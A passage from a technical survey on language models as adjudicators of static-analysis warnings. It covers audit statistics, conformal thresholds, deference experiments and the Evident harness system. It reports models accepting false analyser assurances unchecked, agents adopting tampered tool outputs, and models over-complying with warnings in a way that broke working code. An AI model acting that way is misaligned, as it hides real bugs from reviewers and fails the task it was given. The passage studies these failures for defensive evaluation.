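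Calibration often made a model's confidence scores more accurate without improving the choice of which cases to answer. For one model, CodeBERT, it reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 12.9% to about 2.2%, but accuracy on the answered cases, averaged over all levels of abstention, stayed at about 75%. Calibration rescales the scores but mostly keeps their order, so a model that answers only its most confident half of the cases answers nearly the same ones as before, including any confident mistakes.

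These models were fairly weak, right on 60% to 64% of the functions, and they judged whole functions rather than warnings. Still, the point about order applies to any adjudicator that gives a score. Calibration helps a team find the score that corresponds to a 0.8% chance of a real bug, but it can't separate a real bug from the false alarms if the model gave them similar scores. A shorter paper by Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), *When to Answer and When to Defer*, also criticises existing methods because they identify uncertain cases without helping to resolve them, and proposes a framework meant to do both.

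### Auditing the discarded warnings

Despite these measures, the model will still discard some real bugs, so a team may want to check a sample of the discarded warnings by hand. The sample has to be larger than one might expect.

Take 1,000 warnings, 100 of them real bugs, and an adjudicator with 90% bug retention and 95% false-alarm removal. It discards 10 real bugs and 855 false alarms, 865 warnings in all. A reviewer picks 100 of these at random. The chance that none of the ten bugs is in the sample is

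(765/865) × (764/864) × … × (756/856) ≈ 0.29.

The reviewer would therefore find no bugs in about three audits out of ten, even though the adjudicator has discarded a tenth of the bugs. To have a 95% probability of finding at least one of the ten discarded bugs, the reviewer would have to read about 223 of the discarded warnings, which is a quarter of the reading that the adjudicator was supposed to save.

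Even if an audit of 100 randomly chosen discarded warnings finds no real bugs, the full set of 865 could still contain as many as 24, at 95% confidence. The adjudicator kept 90 real bugs, so it could have kept as few as 90 out of 114, or 79%.

A real audit had the same problem. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, searched AI agent add-ons for code that could run an attacker's commands. Their first stage, a simple text filter rather than a language model, excluded 15,320 add-ons that contained code. They checked 200 of these at random and found one vulnerable add-on, which puts the 95% upper bound on the vulnerable share at 2.4%, or more than 350 of the excluded add-ons. The whole study had confirmed only 315 vulnerable add-ons, so the random sample alone couldn't rule out that the filter had missed more than half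 of the vulnerable ones.

A targeted search was much more informative. The researchers wrote extra rules for variants of dangerous code that the filter might overlook and reviewed 90 of the 172 matches. From these they estimated that the filter had kept about 89% of the vulnerable add-ons and missed about 39. Almost all the misses occurred because the filter didn't read JavaScript files ending in `.mjs` or `.cjs`. Including those files led to 32 more confirmed cases and left an estimated five misses.

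An audit of an adjudicator can also be targeted, because its mistakes cluster. When Xiong and Zhang tested an agent on OWASP programs, most of the bugs it lost belonged to four types of weakness, including weak hashing and weak encryption. Suppose all ten lost bugs in the example are among 100 discarded warnings about cryptography. A reviewer who reads a random 50 of those, half the size of the first audit, has less than a one in a thousand chance of missing all ten. The team still needs to check a random sample of the other discarded warnings, since it may be wrong about where the mistakes are.

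### How many known bugs a test needs

A team can also measure losses directly by giving the adjudicator warnings that people have already confirmed as real. If the true miss rate is *m*, the adjudicator keeps all *n* known bugs with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *m* for which this probability is 5%:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n*, this is close to 3/*n*. Several of the perfect results in the literature come from small tests:

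| Test in which no bug was lost | Real bugs | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroFalse with GPT-5, OpenVuln | 23 | 12.2% |
| BugLens with o3-mini, Suture's warnings | 24 | 11.7% |
| Li and colleagues' system Evident, kernel drivers | 40 | 7.2% |
| Wagner and colleagues, Phi-4 on Mnestix | 49 | 5.9% |

By the same formula, showing a miss rate below 1% takes 299 bugs, or 473 if the adjudicator discards one of them. Tencent's dataset has 105 real bugs from ten months. At that rate, collecting 299 would take more than two years, and the model would probably have changed by then.

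The formula assumes that the bugs are independent and resemble those the adjudicator will see later. It also assumes that nobody used them to choose the model, the prompt or the threshold, which isn't true of the Phi-4 result. The 23 bugs in OpenVuln may not be independent, because they come from only five vulnerabilities. If a model gives the same verdict on every warning about a vulnerability, the test effectively has five cases, and the upper bound is 45%.

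### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Conformal methods are statistical techniques that use known cases to choose a threshold with a guarantee. For an adjudicator that scores warnings, the simplest version finds the lowest score among *n* known real bugs and discards a new warning only if it scores below that.

The guarantee rests on the assumption that the next real bug is exchangeable with the *n* known ones, meaning that every order of the *n* + 1 bugs is equally likely. The new bug is then as likely as any other to have the lowest score, so the system discards it with a probability of at most 1/(*n* + 1). This bound is 2.4% with 40 known bugs and 1% with 99.

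These numbers are averages over all the sets of known bugs a team might have drawn, which is why they look much better than 7.2% and 299. A team with an unlucky set could have a higher miss rate without knowing it. The earlier bound is harder to achieve because it applies, with 95% confidence, to the particular adjudicator the team tested.

Wagner and colleagues came close to this procedure by setting each threshold as high as they could without losing a real weakness. With 275 known weaknesses, a single model would lose at most 1 in 276 new ones, or 0.4%, if the new ones were exchangeable with the old. Weaknesses in OWASP's small Java test programs are clearly not exchangeable with those in Mnestix, which mixes languages and configuration files, and GPT-4o's OWASP threshold would not have been safe there. Exchangeability also fails if the team changes the analyser's rules, if the provider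 updates the model, or if an attacker writes code designed to get a low score.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies to bugs on average and may not hold for each type. An adjudicator could meet its overall target while discarding almost no injection bugs but most weak-hashing bugs. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) addresses this problem for classifiers in general by adjusting the guarantee to how hard a case is. A team could instead set a separate threshold for each type of weakness, but a 1% target would then require 99 known bugs of each type.

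Research on language models has begun to adopt these methods, though mostly for tasks other than judging warnings. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its thresholds for answering questions on separate data, but claims no conformal guarantee, for instance when the data change. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) examines when such guarantees are possible for structured output, and proves a lower limit on how often a system must abstain. A similar limit applies to an adjudicator. If no false alarm scores lower than the lowest-scoring real bug, the only safe threshold keeps every warning.

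## Whether the model checks what the analyser tells it

The adjudicator is useful as a second opinion only if it can be right when the analyser is wrong. Ideally, the two would make their mistakes independently. If *M* is the event that the model is wrong and *S* the event that the static analyser is wrong, independence of errors means that

P(*M* | *S*) = P(*M*),

so the model is no more likely to be wrong when the analyser is. Suppose an analyser makes 100 false statements about a program, and a model that reads the same code unaided misjudges one statement in five. With independent errors, the model would accept about 20 of the false statements. If it believed everything the analyser reported, it would accept all 100, and the second stage would add nothing.

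Errors can coincide because some problems are hard for everyone. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same anti-missile program without discussing it, then ran every version on a million inputs. Each version was right more than 99% of the time. If the versions had failed independently at the observed rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs, but this happened on 1,255. Four programmers, for instance, had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers at limited precision.

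Language models also share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas choosing at random among the wrong answers would give 33%. Some of this agreement is probably because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But when wrong, accurate models agreed more often than weak ones, even if they came from different companies, so a second model is not automatically an independent check, and another run of the same model is even less independent.

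A static analyser and a language model work so differently that they may make errors on different code. However, the model reads the warning before it judges the code, so their errors can also coincide through deference, the model's tendency to accept the warning without checking it against the code.

### True and false notes about the same code

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, measured deference by changing what the model was told while keeping the code the same. They used 916 vulnerable C and C++ functions, each paired with its fixed version, from PrimeVul, a dataset of real vulnerabilities. Their own small analyser wrote notes listing the conditions that hold at each function's risky operations and anything the function fails to guarantee there. The model read the function and the notes and decided whether the function was vulnerable. The study covers 16,572 such audits across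 eleven model configurations from four companies.

One pair comes from the multimedia project GPAC. Much simplified, the vulnerable version is:

```
if (pps_id > 255)        // line 11
    return -1;           // line 12
use(table[pps_id]);      // pps_id may be negative
```

The fix adds a test for negative numbers to line 11. A true note on the vulnerable version says that this test is missing. The false note says that line 12 checks that `pps_id` is at least 0, but line 12 only returns from the function, as anyone who reads it can see.

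Liu and Gao compared six conditions on their main set of 187 pairs:

| Notes given to the model | Versions | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| None | both | 374 |
| All true notes | both | 374 |
| True notes on the operations that the fix affects | both | 189 |
| True notes on other operations | both | 183 |
| False assurance that the missing check exists | vulnerable | 83 |
| False alarm that an existing check is missing | fixed | 97 |

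The most informative comparison is between true and false notes on the same operations. Because the code is identical, any difference in the verdicts comes from the notes, not the difficulty of the function.

True notes barely helped. Giving two DeepSeek configurations all of the notes raised accuracy by two percentage points, and giving deepseek-chat only those on the relevant operations raised it by six. Both gains could be chance. The models may already have identified what the notes described. In a preliminary test on short Python programs, deepseek-chat made 337 statements about which code would run and how the parts were connected, and none was wrong. Its mistakes on vulnerable functions were mostly omissions and errors of judgement.

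deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerabilities when given true notes from the analyser and 64% when given false assurances, so its errors were not independent of the analyser's. False assurances also lowered the detection rates of four of the seven models tested later, by 13 to 19 points.

False alarms had the opposite effect on deepseek-chat, which correctly cleared 67% of the fixed functions with true notes and 79% with false alarms. None of the eleven configurations became significantly less accurate with false alarms. The models' answers suggest that this is because they usually went to the line and found the check when told that it was missing. When told that a check existed, they often repeated this as fact and moved on.

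Liu and Gao also counted how often the answers disputed a false note:

| Model | False alarms disputed | False assurances disputed | Change in detection with false assurances |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 80% | 28% | −11 points |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 49% | 14% | +4 points |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 26% | 7% | −14 points |
| qwen-plus | 36% | 45% | −1 point |
| kimi-k3 | 61% | 24% | −19 points |

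The count relies on a search for certain phrases and misses about a quarter of the disputes, so the true rates are higher. The result for deepseek-v4-pro comes from only 29 functions and is not statistically significant. qwen-plus disputed false assurances more often than false alarms, and the false assurances hardly affected its accuracy on these functions.

### Measuring the direction of the effect

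deepseek-flash seldom disputed false assurances, yet it found no fewer vulnerabilities. It judged 69% of functions vulnerable even without notes, and a model that suspects nearly everything will find most vulnerabilities whatever the notes say. Accuracy can therefore hide deference.

For this reason, Liu and Gao measured how far a false note moves the verdicts towards what it says, compared with true notes on the same operations:

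- *Δ*ₐₛ = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes), on vulnerable functions
- *Δ*ₐₗ = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes), on fixed functions
- *A* = *Δ*ₐₛ − *Δ*ₐₗ

A positive *Δ* means that the model moved towards the false note, and a negative *Δ* means that it moved away. The asymmetry *A* is zero if the model followed assurances and alarms equally, and positive if it followed false assurances more.

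Liu and Gao devised this measure after seeing results from four configurations, where *A* averaged +0.13. They then fixed the hypothesis and analysis in writing before running seven new models. False assurances moved these models towards "safe" by 0.11 on average, while false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 0.06. The mean asymmetry was +0.16 (95% confidence interval +0.10 to +0.24), and six of the seven models had a positive asymmetry. The exception, kimi-k2.6, judged most functions vulnerable under every condition.

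The replication used new models but the same 187 pairs, so it doesn't show that the effect is equally large on other code. On 300 new pairs, false assurances lowered deepseek-chat's detection rate by six points, which could be chance. They lowered the rate for qwen-plus, which had seemed unaffected, by 11 points. When Liu and Gao pooled all their data for each model, the drop was eight points for both.

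### Failing to look and failing to find

A model may accept a false assurance because it doesn't check, or because it checks and gets the answer wrong. To separate the two, Liu and Gao had deepseek-chat do nothing except compare each statement in the notes with the code:

| Statement | Share that deepseek-chat rejected |
|---|---|
| False assurance | 76% |
| False alarm | 79% |
| True assurance | 2% |
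| True concern about a missing guarantee | 45% |

The model can recognise most false assurances when it checks them, so much of its deference in the audits probably comes from not checking. Noticing that something is missing is still harder than finding something that is present. In the 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, deepseek-chat rejected every false statement in 48 of the fixed functions but only 36 of the vulnerable ones.

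The last row of the table is the most worrying for an adjudicator, because a model that rejects 45% of correct concerns could also dismiss many real bugs. A correct concern isn't always a real bug, though, since the missing check may be in another function. Models that check warnings can still judge them badly, and the high rate at which they dispute false alarms isn't evidence that they keep most real bugs.

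### Instructions and separate checks

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to verify the notes. Liu and Gao tried this in two ways. One instruction told the model to quote the relevant code before relying on a note. The other remedy reworded each assurance as something "to verify". The rewording did much better at first but failed on new functions. They then moved the checking into a separate call:

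1. The model receives the code and a list of the analyser's statements.
2. It marks each statement as confirmed, refuted or unclear, and quotes the code that decides the matter.
3. A new prompt asks for the verdict. It contains the confirmed and unclear statements, with the refuted ones listed separately as contradicted by the code.

The table gives the share of vulnerabilities that the model found despite false assurances:

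| Remedy | Model and functions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded assurances | deepseek-chat, main set | 64% | 82% |
| Reworded assurances | deepseek-chat, new functions | 38% | 45% |
| Separate check | deepseek-chat, development set | 59% | 72% |
| Separate check | deepseek-chat, final test | 54% | 66% |
| Separate check | qwen-plus, final test | 78% | 84% |

Rewording gave a seven-point gain on new functions, which could be chance. Liu and Gao had picked the best of four remedies on the same functions they used to measure it, which probably exaggerated the first result. They therefore chose the separate check on a development set and ran the final test once, on 300 other pairs. The 12-point gain for deepseek-chat held up, and the check did not reduce accuracy when the notes were true. qwen-plus gained only six points, and its detection rate with true notes fell by five points,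 but both changes could be chance.

Removing the refuted statements without telling the model raised detection by six points on the development set, about half as much as listing them did. Printing the source line beside each statement didn't help, even when the line plainly contradicted the statement. The separate check doubles the number of model calls.

Experiments with other tools likewise suggest that instructions have a limited effect. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested agents on multi-step tasks and made one tool call in each task go wrong. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. An instruction to check every result made no difference for the two models Kraishan tried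 it on.

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the numbers that a code-running tool returned for arithmetic problems. Six models gave the altered number as their answer 40.2% of the time. Instructing them to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced this modestly, to 30.4%. Two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in at least 87.9% of the runs in which they still went on to give the wrong number.

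The way the number reached the model had a much larger effect than the instruction. When the same numbers came from the user instead of a tool call, the six models adopted 1.8% of them. An agent that runs an analyser itself might therefore defer to its warnings more than a model that receives them in its prompt. But for web search results the two rates were almost the same, so this may not hold for warnings.

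### Which statements to give the model

In the basic two-stage design, the model receives mainly warnings. A warning identifies something that may go wrong, often because a check is missing, and Liu and Gao's results suggest that models test such statements against the code. But models tend to accept facts such as "this path is guarded" without testing them. This favours passing on the warnings unchanged. Adding richer facts from the analyser would require a way to verify them.

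Believing a false assurance is also the worse mistake, because it can lead the adjudicator to discard a real bug. A team that can run only a few separate checks should therefore use them on the assurances.

Assurances can enter the prompt even if the analyser issues only warnings. BugLens, for example, has the model summarise what each check on a value guarantees before it decides whether the bug is possible. If a summary is wrong, the model has given itself a false assurance. Guan and colleagues' system supplies summaries of past false alarms, which may suggest that similar code is safe. Liu and Gao didn't test such material, but checking it separately against the code would also be a sensible precaution. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues found in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) that text written by an outsider, such as the description of a code change, can also sway a verdict.

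These design lessons go beyond what Liu and Gao tested. Their models judged whole functions, with the notes as background, whereas an adjudicator judges one warning at a time. The functions were all in C or C++, most were no longer than 150 lines, and the models saw them without the rest of the program. Most of the models ran without extended reasoning. The false notes were easy to refute because each contradicted code in the same function. A real analyser's mistake might depend on code in another file, and models might then defer to the analyser more.

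The experiment also doesn't account for code that is hard for both the analyser and the model. Liu and Gao chose where to put the false notes, but a real analyser makes its mistakes where the code is hard to analyse. At Tencent, the warnings that every method misjudged came from unusually long functions with many conditions. If such functions also cause many of the analyser's false alarms, the two stages will make mistakes on the same code even if the model doesn't defer to the analyser.

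### Warnings that contradict the task

Models sometimes act on false alarms. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) used an analyser to guide three models in writing Python programs. In one of their methods, Semgrep checks the program after each new line. If it issues a warning, the system deletes the code from that line onwards, adds the warning and a recommended fix to the prompt, and lets the model continue. The prompt includes an instruction to follow the recommendation only if it doesn't conflict with the task.

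One set of tasks required a web server to accept connections from outside its own machine. Semgrep warns about this setting because it can expose a server to attackers. In 79 of 83 cases, the models removed the setting despite the instruction, which made the server unreachable. Lunghi and colleagues call this overcompliance, and it could look like an improvement in security. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the share of programs the test attacks could exploit fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%.

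This seems to conflict with Liu and Gao's finding that models check false alarms, but the warnings were false for different reasons. In Liu and Gao's functions, the model could find the supposedly missing check in the code. Here the server did use the setting that Semgrep warned about, and only the task description showed that the setting was necessary. The models were also writing code and had been given a recommended fix, so following the warning was easy. An adjudicator may have similar trouble with warnings that are false because of how a program will be used, and may keep them for a person to read.

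Overcompliance wasn't universal. Another Semgrep rule warns about web requests to addresses that the program computes as it runs, and many tasks required such requests. When this rule interrupted DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the model kept the code in 53.4% of cases.

Lunghi and colleagues also found that the guiding analyser was unreliable for evaluating the resulting programs. On RiskyPy, a set of tasks that tend to produce warnings, they compared four analyser-guided methods with unguided generation on each of the three models. Guidance significantly increased the share of working programs without warnings in all 12 comparisons, by 12 to 48 percentage points. When a separate language model judged whether the programs worked and were secure, only two of the 12 comparisons showed a significant gain in the share that met both criteria, and in seven the share fell.

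The judge agreed with two human experts on 74% and 72% of a sample of 50 programs, although the experts agreed with each other on only 66%. Its errors could hide some real gains, but they probably don't explain the whole difference. The models had received the analyser's warnings while writing, so a program without warnings mainly showed that they had avoided the patterns the analyser flags.

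## Letting a sound analyser make the final decision

In most of the designs above, the model's verdict determines whether a warning disappears, so a confident mistake can hide a real bug. In Evident, which Li and colleagues presented in 2026, a second, sound analyser makes that decision. The first analyser runs unmodified. For each of its warnings, the model writes an analysis harness, a small program that sets up the state the second analyser needs to examine one piece of code precisely. Evident discards the warning only if the second analyser rules out the reported error in the harness.

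This second analyser is Eva, part of Frama-C, a platform for analysing C programs. Eva over-approximates by computing, for each variable, a set that includes every value the variable could have. Frama-C's *github action eva sarif*, the documentation of a tool that runs Eva after each code change, contrasts Eva with bug finders, which don't guarantee exhaustive results. Analysing a whole kernel this precisely is impractical, but Li and colleagues point out that Eva often needs only a fraction of the code to rule out a reported error.

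Engineers already write harnesses by hand. In *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2025) wrote 73 for parts of four embedded operating systems and averaged 87 minutes each. A reviewer at Tencent needs ten to twenty minutes to judge a warning, so writing a harness by hand for every warning would take several times as long as reviewing the warnings. The design therefore only makes sense if a model can write the harnesses.

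### A negative number that becomes 17

Li and colleagues' main example comes from a sound driver in the Android kernel. Simplified, and with an array of 16 elements, the code is:

```
long v = request[0];             // 64-bit number from the user
if (v > 16) return ERROR;
int n = v;                       // keeps only the lowest 32 bits
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    items[i] = request[i + 1];   // warning: i may be outside 0 to 15
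```

The second line rejects anything above 16, so the loop seems to write at most 16 elements, and "false alarm" looks like a reasonable verdict. But `n` has only 32 bits, so the third line drops the upper half of `v`. Suppose the user sends

*v* = −(2³² − 17) = −4,294,967,279.

This number is negative, so it passes the check. Adding 2³² to a number doesn't change its lowest 32 bits, so `n` becomes 17. The loop runs 17 times, and the last iteration writes to `items[16]`, past the end of the array. A reviewer who tried −1 would miss the problem, because −1 is still −1 in 32 bits and the loop doesn't run. In *asoc*, the note attached to the vendor's patch, Ahire likewise explains that a negative long value becomes positive when the driver assigns it to an int.

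An analysis based on ranges finds the error without having to guess the right number. The table follows the ranges through the code as written, and through a version that also rejects negative values of `v`:

| | As written | Negative values rejected |
|---|---|---|
| `v` at the start | −2⁶³ to 2⁶³ − 1 | −2⁶³ to 2⁶³ − 1 |
| `v` after the check | −2⁶³ to 16 | 0 to 16 |
| `n` | −2³¹ to 2³¹ − 1 | 0 to 16 |
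| `i` at the write | 0 to 2³¹ − 2 | 0 to 15 |
| Error at the write | possible | ruled out |

The result depends on the first row. Suppose the harness let `v` range only from 0 to 100, which might seem sensible for a count. After the check, `v` would lie between 0 and 16 even in the faulty code, and the analyser would correctly prove that the harness is safe. Evident would discard a real bug because of that proof.

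### From the warning to the harness

Evident handles each warning in six steps:

1. It reads the value flow and the chain of function calls from the first analyser's report.
2. It lists the functions on that chain as possible entry points.
3. The model chooses an entry point and writes a harness in C that calls it.
4. Evident compiles the harness together with the driver's own code and checks it. If something fails, the model receives the error message and can revise the harness a limited number of times.
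5. Eva analyses the accepted harness.
6. A fixed rule turns Eva's result into an outcome for the warning.

The harness can start at any function in the call chain *f*₀, *f*₁, …, *f*ₘ, where *f*ₘ contains the sink, and follow the rest of the chain. In the sound driver, *f*₀ is the kernel function that receives the user's request, and *f*₃ is the driver function with the loop. Starting at *f*₀ keeps every check that the kernel performs on the way, but the model has to set up a lot of kernel state. Starting at *f*₃ needs less setup but skips those checks, so Eva may consider inputs that the kernel would have rejected. This can keep a false alarm in the list, but it can't hide a bug.

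The model contributes fairly little. The driver code comes from the kernel, with the same build settings, and Evident supplies simplified versions of some kernel functions. The model adds the surrounding objects and connects them, for example by linking a control object to the driver function that handles it. While planning, it can look up definitions in the kernel source. Eva reads the conditions from the code itself, whereas the solver in LLM4PFA depends on the model's translation of them.

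The model may not choose numbers for the inputs. For each numeric input `x`, it writes

```
x = abstract_value(x);
```

and Evident gives `x` every value that its C type allows. In the example, `v` has the type `long`, so its range automatically includes −(2³² − 17). The model decides only where an input enters. Pointers and links between objects work differently, because the driver needs valid objects to run at all, so the model sets these up concretely. Evident also forbids filling a whole object with zeros, a common shortcut in C, because that would silently fix fields the model hadn't looked at.

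### Three checks on the harness

Models still made mistakes that could have hidden a bug, and Evident looks for three types of them. Li and colleagues found these examples in harnesses from their own runs:

| Check | Mistake in the harness | Effect on the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Input range | It returned early if an index was too large, before calling the driver | Eva never considered the values that could cause the error |
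| Sink reachability | It built an object with one field where the driver expected a larger structure | Eva found a certain error early on and stopped before the sink |
| Path reachability | It left a callback function unset, so the driver took a fallback route | Eva analysed the sink but skipped part of the reported value flow |

For the input range, Evident first checks that the harness assigns full-range values to numeric inputs. It then has Eva compute each input's possible values right after the assignment (*A*) and again right before the harness enters the driver (*B*). *A* must contain every value of the type, and *B* must contain every value in *A*. In the first mistake in the table, *B* lacks the large indices, so the check fails. The driver's own limits apply only after the harness enters it, so they can't make the check fail.

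The sink check is necessary because an analysis that never reaches the sink can still end normally and report nothing there. Like Astrée, Eva doesn't continue past an error that is certain to occur. In the second mistake, the driver reads beyond the end of the undersized object, and every execution ends at that point. Evident accepts a harness only if Eva reaches the sink and evaluates it.

The path check looks for gaps in the value flow. If Eva reaches a later step but not an earlier one, the harness has probably bypassed part of the reported route. Unreached steps at the end of the route are not necessarily a fault, because the driver may legitimately reject the input and return.

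Once a harness passes, Eva analyses it quickly at low precision. If that takes too long, Evident retries up to twice with simpler settings. After a quick analysis has finished, Eva tries again at high precision for up to 15 minutes, and if this second analysis runs out of time, the quick result stands. There are three possible outcomes:

| Result | Evident's label | What happens to the warning |
|---|---|---|
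| Eva rules out the reported error | `not_a_bug` | Evident discards it |
| Eva finishes but can't rule out the error | `still_a_bug` | A person reads it |
| No harness passes the checks, or Eva gives no usable result | `unresolved` | A person reads it |

The second label is misleading because it doesn't mean the bug has been shown to be real. Imprecision in Eva leads to the same label. The third label corresponds to an undecided verdict.

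### The test on Android drivers

Li and colleagues tested Evident on 200 warnings about Android drivers, 126 from Suture and 74 from a CodeQL analysis. Of these, 40 were real bugs and 160 were false alarms. They compared it with BugLens, their earlier system, and with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex could search the complete kernel source and could abstain. In a second configuration, they also instructed Codex to prioritise avoiding missed bugs. They ran each system three times on every warning and used the most common outcome.

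| Model | System | False alarms removed, of 160 | Real bugs discarded, of 40 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Evident | 102 | 0 | 71.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 124 | 18 | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex, told to be careful | 123 | 11 | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Evident | 98 | 0 | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | Evident | 94 | 0 | 67.0% |
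| GLM-5.1 | BugLens | 132 | 17 | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Evident | 78 | 0 | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | BugLens | 28 | 4 | 32.0% |

Evident kept all 40 real bugs with every model, while the other systems lost some with every model. With GPT-5.5, it left 25 more false alarms than BugLens but kept 14 more real bugs. If each false alarm takes twenty minutes to read, the extra ones take a little over eight hours, or about 36 minutes for each additional bug kept. It is worth spending that time unless missed bugs are almost harmless.

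The instruction to be careful was worth giving, because it kept seven real bugs from being dismissed and left only one more false alarm in place. Codex abstained on one warning without the instruction and on four with it, and all of these warnings were real bugs. But it still confidently dismissed 11 other real bugs.

With weaker models, Evident left more warnings unresolved but did not lose bugs. GPT-5.5 left one warning unresolved, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left 14, GLM-5.1 left 23 and GPT-5.4 mini left 47. With every model, Evident removed between 64% and 68% of the false alarms on which it reached a decision. The models therefore differed mainly in how often they could produce a valid harness, and when they failed, a person had more to read.

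Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that BugLens kept every real bug with o3-mini, so its losses in the new test need explaining. The new test used other models, and BugLens's results had already varied a lot between models in the earlier one. The labels also changed. The earlier paper counted 25 real bugs among the warnings it used, because BugLens looks for errors that do harm, whereas the new labels count any reported error that can occur. Li and colleagues therefore switched off the step in which BugLens drops harmless errors. With the step on, BugLens would probably have discarded even more of the 40. Three of BugLens's four developers also worked on Evident, so they are unlikely to have set it up badly out of unfamiliarity.

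One false alarm shows what Eva contributes. A driver function copies at most 18 pairs of values into two 18-element arrays, so neither array can overflow. The code uses different names for the limit and the array size, but both names stand for 18. With BugLens, GPT-5.4 mini identified the need to compare the two numbers, but it never looked them up and kept the warning. With Evident, the same model only had to build a harness that called the function. Compiling the harness replaced both names with 18, and Eva ruled out the overflow.

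In another case, the suspicious code runs only if a helper function returns true. The source has two versions of this helper, one returning true and one returning false, and a build setting chooses between them. The setting was off in the kernel under test, so the code could never run. A model reading the source has to find that setting, whereas Eva analyses only the version that the build selects.

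Each Evident attempt with GPT-5.5 cost about $0.50 in model fees, about the same as BugLens, while Codex cost $1.20. Three attempts on each of 200 warnings would cost about $300. Eva accounts for most of the run time. A case takes about ten minutes on average, so 200 cases in a row would take about 33 hours, but they can run in parallel. LLM4PFA was much faster at Tencent, taking between 13 seconds and a minute per warning, though on simpler code.

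### Which parts of the design prevent losses

Li and colleagues also removed parts of Evident, using GPT-5.5 throughout:

| Version | False alarms removed, of 160 | Real bugs discarded, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Model chooses input values, no checks on the harness | 116 | 9 |
| Full-range inputs, no checks on the harness | 99 | 1 |
| Full-range inputs and checks, but the model decides at the end | 98 | 4 |
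| Complete system | 102 | 0 |

Using full-range inputs made the largest difference. When the model could choose the input values, Eva remained as sound as before, but its proofs applied to the wrong programs. Eight of the nine lost bugs were missed because the model had set too narrow a range. These narrow ranges also explain why this version removed the most false alarms.

The checks saved only one more bug with GPT-5.5. To rule out luck in generating new harnesses, Li and colleagues applied the checks and repairs to the old ones, and again no bug was missed. The checks seem to matter more with weaker models. Across the other three, six outcomes on real bugs were unresolved, all because the harness failed a check. Two harnesses restricted an input, three didn't reach the sink and one skipped part of the route. Without the checks, Eva might have declared some of these harnesses safe.

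The third version is a compromise in which the model makes the final decision after seeing the harness, Eva's result and the kernel source. The model mostly followed Eva, and on balance its departures made the result worse. It removed four fewer false alarms than Eva did alone, although one might expect it to recognise some that Eva was too imprecise to dismiss. It also discarded four real bugs. In three of these cases, it got C's integer handling wrong, which is also the subject of the sound-driver example. In the fourth, it judged the reported operation safe despite Eva's alarm.

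### What the checks leave open

Eva's proof is about the harness. It applies to the real program only on the assumption that if some execution of the program triggers the error, some execution of the harness does too. The three checks can reveal signs that this assumption is false, but they can't prove it true.

A harness could, for instance, take two full-range inputs `a` and `b` and contain this line before it calls the driver:

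```
if (a > b) return 0;
```

Each input keeps its full range when looked at separately, since `a` can still take any value as long as `b` is at least as large. The input check compares one input at a time, so it would pass. If the bug occurs only when `a` is larger than `b`, Eva would never analyse the case that triggers it, and Evident could discard the warning. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the check doesn't cover relations between inputs.

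Pointers leave a similar gap, because the model sets them up concretely. If a bug needs two pointers to refer to the same object and the harness points them to separate objects, the analysis misses the bug. The path check establishes that Eva can reach each step of the value flow, but not that a single execution goes through all of them. The result also depends on Evident's simplified kernel functions, since a function that does less than the original could hide an error.

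A handwritten harness can also find nothing when a bug is present. To test their harnesses, Amusuo and colleagues put 89 known bugs back into the four operating systems. The harnesses exposed 66. Another eight appeared only with higher limits on how far the tool followed the program, and ten stayed undetected because the tool ran out of memory. They used bounded model checking, which examines loops only up to a set number of rounds. Eva covers all rounds by over-approximating, so it wouldn't miss bugs for that reason. *HarnessLLM* (2026) uses models to write harnesses for Rust programs, but it also relies on bounded checking and warns that small bounds may miss real bugs.

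The test can't establish how often Evident loses a bug. Keeping all 40 bugs is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 7.2%, even if the bugs are independent. They may not be, because 39 of them come from two groups of drivers. Li and colleagues also developed the checks on the same 200 warnings used in the test. They used a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and froze the checks before the final test. This avoids fitting the checks to the tested models, but they could still be fitted to the warnings.

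A more certain drawback is the number of false alarms that remain. With GPT-5.5, people would still have to read 98 of the 200 warnings, 58 of them false. Li and colleagues examined these 58 and found several causes, some of which overlap:

- In 22 cases, the code contained what was needed to rule out the error, but Eva wasn't precise enough.
- In 21, Evident's stand-in for a function left out a limit that the real function guarantees.
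- In nine, the harness skipped a check that a calling function performs.
- In four, the harness built an object incorrectly, for example a table without its end marker.

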